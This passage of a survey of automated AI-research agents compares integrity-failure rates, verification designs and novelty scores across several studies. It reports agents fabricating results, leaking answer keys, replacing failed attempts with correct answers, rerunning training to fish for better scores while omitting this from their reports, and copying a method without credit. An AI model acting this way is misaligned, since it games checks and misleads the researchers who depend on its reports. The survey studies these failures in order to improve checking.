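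An AI system may also recognise a problem and still fail to avoid it. In one task by Yang and colleagues, a shop set its advertising budget according to the previous month's sales, so a correlation between advertising and sales could not show that the advertising worked. Gemini noted this problem in its code but used a simpler method anyway, and reported a return of about 1,099%.

The scoring could also account for some of the difference. Two scientists who run the same analysis should get the same number, but they can reasonably disagree about what it means. The evaluation had only two final labels, so a debatable interpretation could count as refuted.

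### Comparing the rates

| Study and date | What the rate counts | Rate | Who judged | Systems or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, May 2025 | Tasks with made-up or placeholder results | 8 of 10 (80%) | LLM judge | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Luo and colleagues, September 2025 | Selections of the worst candidate after the test scores were swapped | 98 of 200 (49%) | None needed | Template-free AI Scientist, with o3-mini writing the code |
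| Mitchener and colleagues, November 2025 | Refuted statements in reports | 21 of 102 (21%) | Expert scientists | Kosmos |
| Yang and colleagues, May 2026 | Runs with misconduct on impossible tasks | 36 of 231 (16%) | Human annotators | Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, October 2026 | Submissions that failed the integrity check | 114 of 135 (84%) | GPT-6 Astra | Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
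| Alfaqeeh and colleagues, October 2026 | Submissions that failed the same check with a new judge | 18 of 30 (60%) | Claude Opus 5.5 | The same nine agents |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues, October 2026 | Unsupported numbers found elsewhere in the agent's files | 47 of 53 (89%, or 81% weighted) | Two of the researchers | The same nine agents |

These rates can't be meaningfully averaged because they count different things. A submission fails if it breaks any one of about 18 criteria, so the failure rate is much higher per submission than per criterion. In the data from Lee and colleagues, 84% of submissions failed, but only 20% of the individual criteria did (469 of 2,376). The 81% from Alfaqeeh and colleagues describes numbers already found to be unsupported, so it isn't an error rate.

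The table also doesn't show whether systems are improving, because the 80% from 2025 counts only made-up results, while the 84% from 2026 includes faults as small as a missing repeat. Hard-coded results appeared in only 2 of the 135 submissions in 2026, which suggests that crude faking has become less common, though the tasks and judges were different. Averaging would also hide large differences between agents, since GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of 15 integrity checks and six of the others passed none.

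### What the literature could have prevented

Using existing literature could help most with designing experiments. Looking up the usual metrics and baseline scores could have prevented some arbitrary choices of metric and some of the misreported baselines, which appeared in 15 submissions. But a system also has to act on what it finds. The AI Scientist had access to the best known accuracy in the leakage tests and still reported 100%. In the benchmark test, access to the best known scores led it to choose easier datasets.

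Existing papers can't show how many repeats a system ran, which of its runs produced a number, or whether its code matches its description. They also can't supply missing data or stop a system from selecting results by their test scores. Lee and colleagues gave every agent the original paper, its code and data, and web access, but 114 of 135 submissions still failed the integrity check. Even with extensive reading, Kosmos got about 18% of its statements about the literature wrong.

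None of these six studies compares error rates between more and less novel ideas. Lee and colleagues gave all nine agents the same unpublished directions, so the large differences between agents do not come from some choosing bolder topics. The complete papers that Chen and colleagues tested averaged about 7 out of 10 for novelty and about 4 for soundness, but these averages do not show that the more novel papers were less sound.

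Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may fake results because their ideas are infeasible. If that is right and more novel ideas are less feasible, pushing for novelty would increase fabrication, but they did not test this. Infeasible work need not be novel. Claude invented the maintenance schedule during a routine task whose only problem was an empty file.

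## Checks that re-run the work, and how new the checked research is

Published papers can't show what an automated-research system did in its own experiments, so some designers check the experiments directly. The simplest check is a provenance check, which links every reported number to an output file. Re-running the code also confirms that it produces that output. But faulty code gives the same wrong answer every time, so neither check would have exposed the overlap between training and test data in the penalty paper. To find such an error, a reviewer has to read the code and decide whether it tests the claim. A model from a different family suits this job better than the model that wrote the code, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes.

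### A permanent record of the evidence

*YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) describes a system that combines these checks. It keeps a separate file that lists every hypothesis, the tests it has passed or failed, and the files that hold the evidence. Most systems instead track a project in the model's running conversation, and lose parts of it when the conversation gets too long.

Given a topic, YouRA searches the literature for gaps and stages a debate among six simulated researchers to settle on a hypothesis. It splits the hypothesis into three to seven smaller ones, each with its own test. After every experiment, a detector looks for placeholder data and hard-coded results. If it finds any, the system must repair the code before using the output. If an essential test still fails, the system redesigns the hypothesis or goes back to choosing a question. A Claude model does the research, but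 GPT-5.2 decides what happens next. GPT-5.2 receives only a summary of the file and the latest output, so its decisions don't depend on the long research conversation.

Before writing the paper, YouRA labels each prediction as supported, partly supported, refuted or inconclusive. Three simulated reviewers then examine the draft. One compares every claim and number with the recorded results, another judges whether a busy reader would keep reading, and the third challenges the novelty claims and the choice of baselines. All three run on the same Claude model that wrote the draft, so their review offers little protection against errors that model tends to miss.

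Woo and colleagues compared YouRA with the template-free AI Scientist and with MLR-Agent, the system that Chen and colleagues built for their benchmark. Each system wrote papers on ten of the benchmark's tasks with three Claude models. Four LLM judges with access to the code, results and logs scored the papers.

| Results for 30 papers per system | MLR-Agent | AI Scientist, template-free | YouRA |
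|---|---|---|---|
| Average soundness (1–10) | 3.19 | 3.65 | 4.49 |
| Average novelty (1–10) | 5.44 | 5.27 | 5.42 |
| Average overall score (1–10) | 3.71 | 3.93 | 4.57 |
| Papers that used real data, according to two automated checks | 11 | 17 | 27 |
| Estimated number of genuine errors | 429 | 298 | 317 |

YouRA scored higher overall than both other systems, and both differences are statistically significant. Its record-keeping may not explain all of the lead, because the three systems had different tools and budgets.

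The error estimates in the table are based on flags from the LLM judges. Three evaluators checked 270 flags, 90 for each system, and confirmed 203 (75.2%). They confirmed flags for made-up methods most often (92 of 102) and flags for non-existent references least often (32 of 62). A fourth evaluator rechecked 90 of the flags and agreed with the first verdict on 69, so the human verdicts are also somewhat uncertain. Woo and colleagues calculated the estimates by multiplying each system's flags by the share that the evaluators had confirmed.

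YouRA's extra checks made its papers much more likely to use real data. YouRA also had clearly fewer errors than MLR-Agent, but its error count was not statistically distinguishable from that of the AI Scientist, which uses a simpler process. The evaluators examined only errors the judges had flagged, so we don't know how many the judges missed.

### Reading the paper and running the code

GPT-6.1 Sol did the research, and Fujimura gave the review to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from another company. The reviewer received a copy of each draft with all its records and a script that regenerated the reported numbers, tables and figures. It reproduced the numbers in all five first drafts, so its main criticisms were about what the numbers meant. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Another draft claimed that numerical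 summaries of satellite images helped to match similar wetlands, although scrambled summaries had changed the results just as much. After the review, the research agent rewrote that claim to say the benefit was not established. It adopted all 40 criticisms at least in part, but nobody reviewed the final versions.

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues at the company alphaXiv and elsewhere, tested several kinds of review on a much larger scale. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so that other agents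 could check the results by running code. A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though these disclosed the limitation. Their objections were therefore almost useless for judging whether the authors had dealt with the problem.

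The journal's editor, also an agent, had better results by reading code. When the journal ran out of credit and its referees went offline, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

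Linking the paper's numbers to saved files would not have caught the script that replaced failed attempts, because its false results were saved too and would have matched the paper. Agents elsewhere in the project recomputed the main findings from saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. This suggests that those findings were copied correctly, but the same check would miss false results in the saved output.

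Objections based on reading a paper can still be useful leads. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and minor ones did so in 24 of 120 (20%). The referees could evidently tell serious problems from lesser ones to some extent, but someone had to run the tests to find out which objections were right. The automated auditor that Luo and colleagues tested also needed more than the paper's text.

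### Null results that prove too much

An agent can run the code and still misread the result. Maier reports that 552 of the agents' abstracts described null results, and that in 68% of these the agents treated a statistically non-significant result as proof that no effect existed.

If a baseline answers 75% of 500 questions correctly and a new method answers 77% of another 500, the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the true effect runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, so the experiment is too small to show whether the method helps. It would be wrong to conclude in the abstract that "the method has no effect", even if every number reported there is accurate.

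Such mistakes matter more when other agents read the papers. The project gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. This could help fill the gap in the published record, which contains few null results. But if most of the null results are overstated, later agents may avoid ideas that nobody has properly tested. Some of the negative findings had nothing to do with the ideas being tested. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of a model's ability to improve itself.

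### Agent studies next to human papers

Ahmad and colleagues also compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a ten-point scale without seeing the authors' names. According to Maier, the agent studies scored 2.08 points higher for how well their claims fitted the evidence, 2.01 higher for experimental rigour and 1.27 higher for reproducibility. They scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance.

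The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The rigour therefore seems to come from one laboratory's procedure rather than from agents in general. If many of that laboratory's studies repeated earlier work, the procedure could also explain some of the lower novelty, since a replication isn't meant to be new.

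There is reason to doubt the scores for how well claims fit the evidence. The agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions, and most of the null abstracts overstated their results. It seems more likely that judges who read only the text reward careful-sounding language than that human preprints overclaim even more. In the same project, all 21 text-only judge setups failed a basic check with scrambled text. The novelty scores also call for caution, because Bao and colleagues found only weak agreement between LLM judges and scientists.

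A second comparison covered the agents' largest topic, continual learning, which means training a model on new material without losing what it learned before. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted in 2025 or 2026. Ninety percent of the human papers contributed something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a previously unknown phenomenon, compared with only 20% of the agent studies. More of the human papers also proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline (76% against 11%). Most of the agent studies did no more than diagnose a problem in a test environment that the agents had built.

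This comparison is unfair to the agents because conferences reject most submissions and favour new methods, while the agent sample included ordinary work. By a rough calculation, a conference with the 32% acceptance rate of ICLR's main conference in 2025 would take 40 of the 125 agent studies. If those 40 included all of the about 25 studies that introduced something new, the share would rise from 20% to 63%, still well short of the 90% for human papers. Only about 14 studies had a fix that beat the strongest baseline, so the share for fixes could reach 35%, compared with 76% for human papers.

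Human researchers also drop weak projects before submitting them, so the real selection is stricter than 32%. This selection could perhaps explain the whole gap in new concepts, but it would have to be very strict to explain the gap in successful fixes. The agents also had different incentives, because they could earn full credit for diagnosing a problem without fixing it. The matched preprints are a fairer comparison group, but models rated them, and in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, LLM judges preferred machine-written questions where experts preferred human ones. The true gap in novelty is probably larger than the 0.39-point difference suggests and smaller than the difference between 20% and 90% suggests.

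### Questions whose answers the agents could not look up

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the conference NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and web access. The study then had the original authors grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers, instead of using LLM judges or comparisons with selected papers.

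Except for one software bug that people had to fix, the agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty servers and running hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. But both authors said that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, and they rated originality (3 and 2 out of 4) at least as high as any other quality.

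The agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and gave it up when the result was negative. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper about tabular data, objected that it concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal exists. Most of the null abstracts in Ahmad and colleagues' project contained the same error, and here it turned a potentially new finding into a weak negative one.

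Reviews by other models identified many of the faults that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

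Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and nearly all the failures recurred. Both models now have successors.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task with a clear score, set by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods.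 Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their reasoning shows awareness that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant misrepresentation of results. The difference may be due to the tasks, since having a score to beat gives an agent a reason to keep rerunning training that it would not have if it could publish a negative result.

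GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch AI had built the test and had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither fully matched the original. Astra got the best score by partly copying the paper's method, which its report did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several poor results. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show how often agents would fall short on others, but it suggests that they have difficulty carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

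### Gains over published methods

ScientistTwo, a Google system, has a much better record. Pfister reports that it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems (80.4%), by 25.2% on average.

The problems came from papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, including 64 from papers that one conference selected as spotlights. Each came with working code and published scores to beat. The system lists the limitations of the published method, generates ideas to overcome them, and ranks the ideas by an automated novelty score. It tries the highest-ranked ideas on part of the benchmark and runs the promising ones on all of it. Later ideas build on the results of earlier ones. Once it has a winning idea, the system tests which components matter, writes the paper, and runs extra experiments in response to a simulated reviewer.

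The average gain gives too favourable a picture. The median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains must have pulled the average up. Relative gains can be large when the starting value is small. For example, an error rate that falls from 2% to 1% counts as a 50% improvement. Both figures also leave out the 21 problems the system failed on. The system also tunes its ideas and picks the best one using results on the full benchmark, which favours lucky results, as does the stopping rule in Jr. AI Scientist.

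Much of the disagreement with Epoch AI's test comes from how success is defined. ScientistTwo counts as successful if it beats the published method by any amount. Sol's small improvement would have met that standard, but Epoch AI scored it as 15% of what a good human idea had achieved. A better score also doesn't show that the method is new. ScientistTwo and AutoSOTA, a system that mainly adjusts existing code, both improved on the same four ICLR papers. AutoSOTA made only small edits to settings and added no new component, yet its median gain on those papers was 5.0%, compared with 2.2% for ScientistTwo.

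No human experts reviewed ScientistTwo's papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer would have accepted 72.1% of them, a little below its rate for the accepted NeurIPS papers in the set (76.3%) and far below its rate for the spotlight papers (96.9%). Counting the 21 failures as rejections lowers ScientistTwo's rate to about 58%. The reviewer was not used to develop ScientistTwo, but it was too lenient with the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

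ScientistTwo's record on checking is stronger. An audit re-ran the code for 50 of its papers and reproduced the reported scores in all of them. But in 11 of the 50, the code did not match the described method, which again shows that a score can be reproducible even when the paper misdescribes the method that produced it. After Pfister's team added an agent to repair such mismatches, the audit found none in 49 papers. The agent checks for the same faults as the audit, so this result is less surprising than it seems, but the repairs are still useful.

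### Whether checking makes research less novel

YouRA's results show no sign that checks suppress new ideas. Woo and colleagues removed four of its components one at a time, including the permanent record and the separate controller. Average novelty fell each time, from 5.42 to between 4.98 and 5.21, while soundness fell much further in most cases. MLR-Agent, which lacks these components, scored almost the same for novelty as the full YouRA. However, the scores come from LLM judges, which may rate a paper as less novel simply because it is worse.

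Mathematics provides a clearer case. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how, in September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. It took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and verify it. Human mathematicians had been developing a related approach, so the agents' ideas may not all have been original. Still, strict checking did not prevent an important new result. However, Lean can't guarantee that the formal statement means what people think it means. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, notes such a gap in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication.

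Checks in other fields can restrict novelty indirectly by limiting what a system chooses to study. Fujimura's agent needed a recent technology, public outputs and public data to test its answers against, and four of its five studies used the same kind of satellite data. The 35 laboratories mostly studied small language models, where results were easy to verify. Such checks would exclude even a good question if it needed a new instrument, a private dataset or a year of observation.

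AI agents also lack new ideas when the only check is a simple score. The company Prime Intellect ran several recent models on a task with rapid feedback and no internet access, partly because agents in its earlier experiments may have relied too much on existing proposals. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked all resembled published ones. The agents could not look up papers during the task, so the familiar ideas probably came from their training.

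The systems' weakness at producing new ideas seems mostly separate from how their work is checked. In the two cases that Kirgis and colleagues examined, poor checking even made the research less novel, because the agents abandoned ambitious hypotheses after tests too small to rule them out. Requiring a minimum sample size before an agent could drop a hypothesis would reduce false null results and give more of the unusual ideas a proper test.
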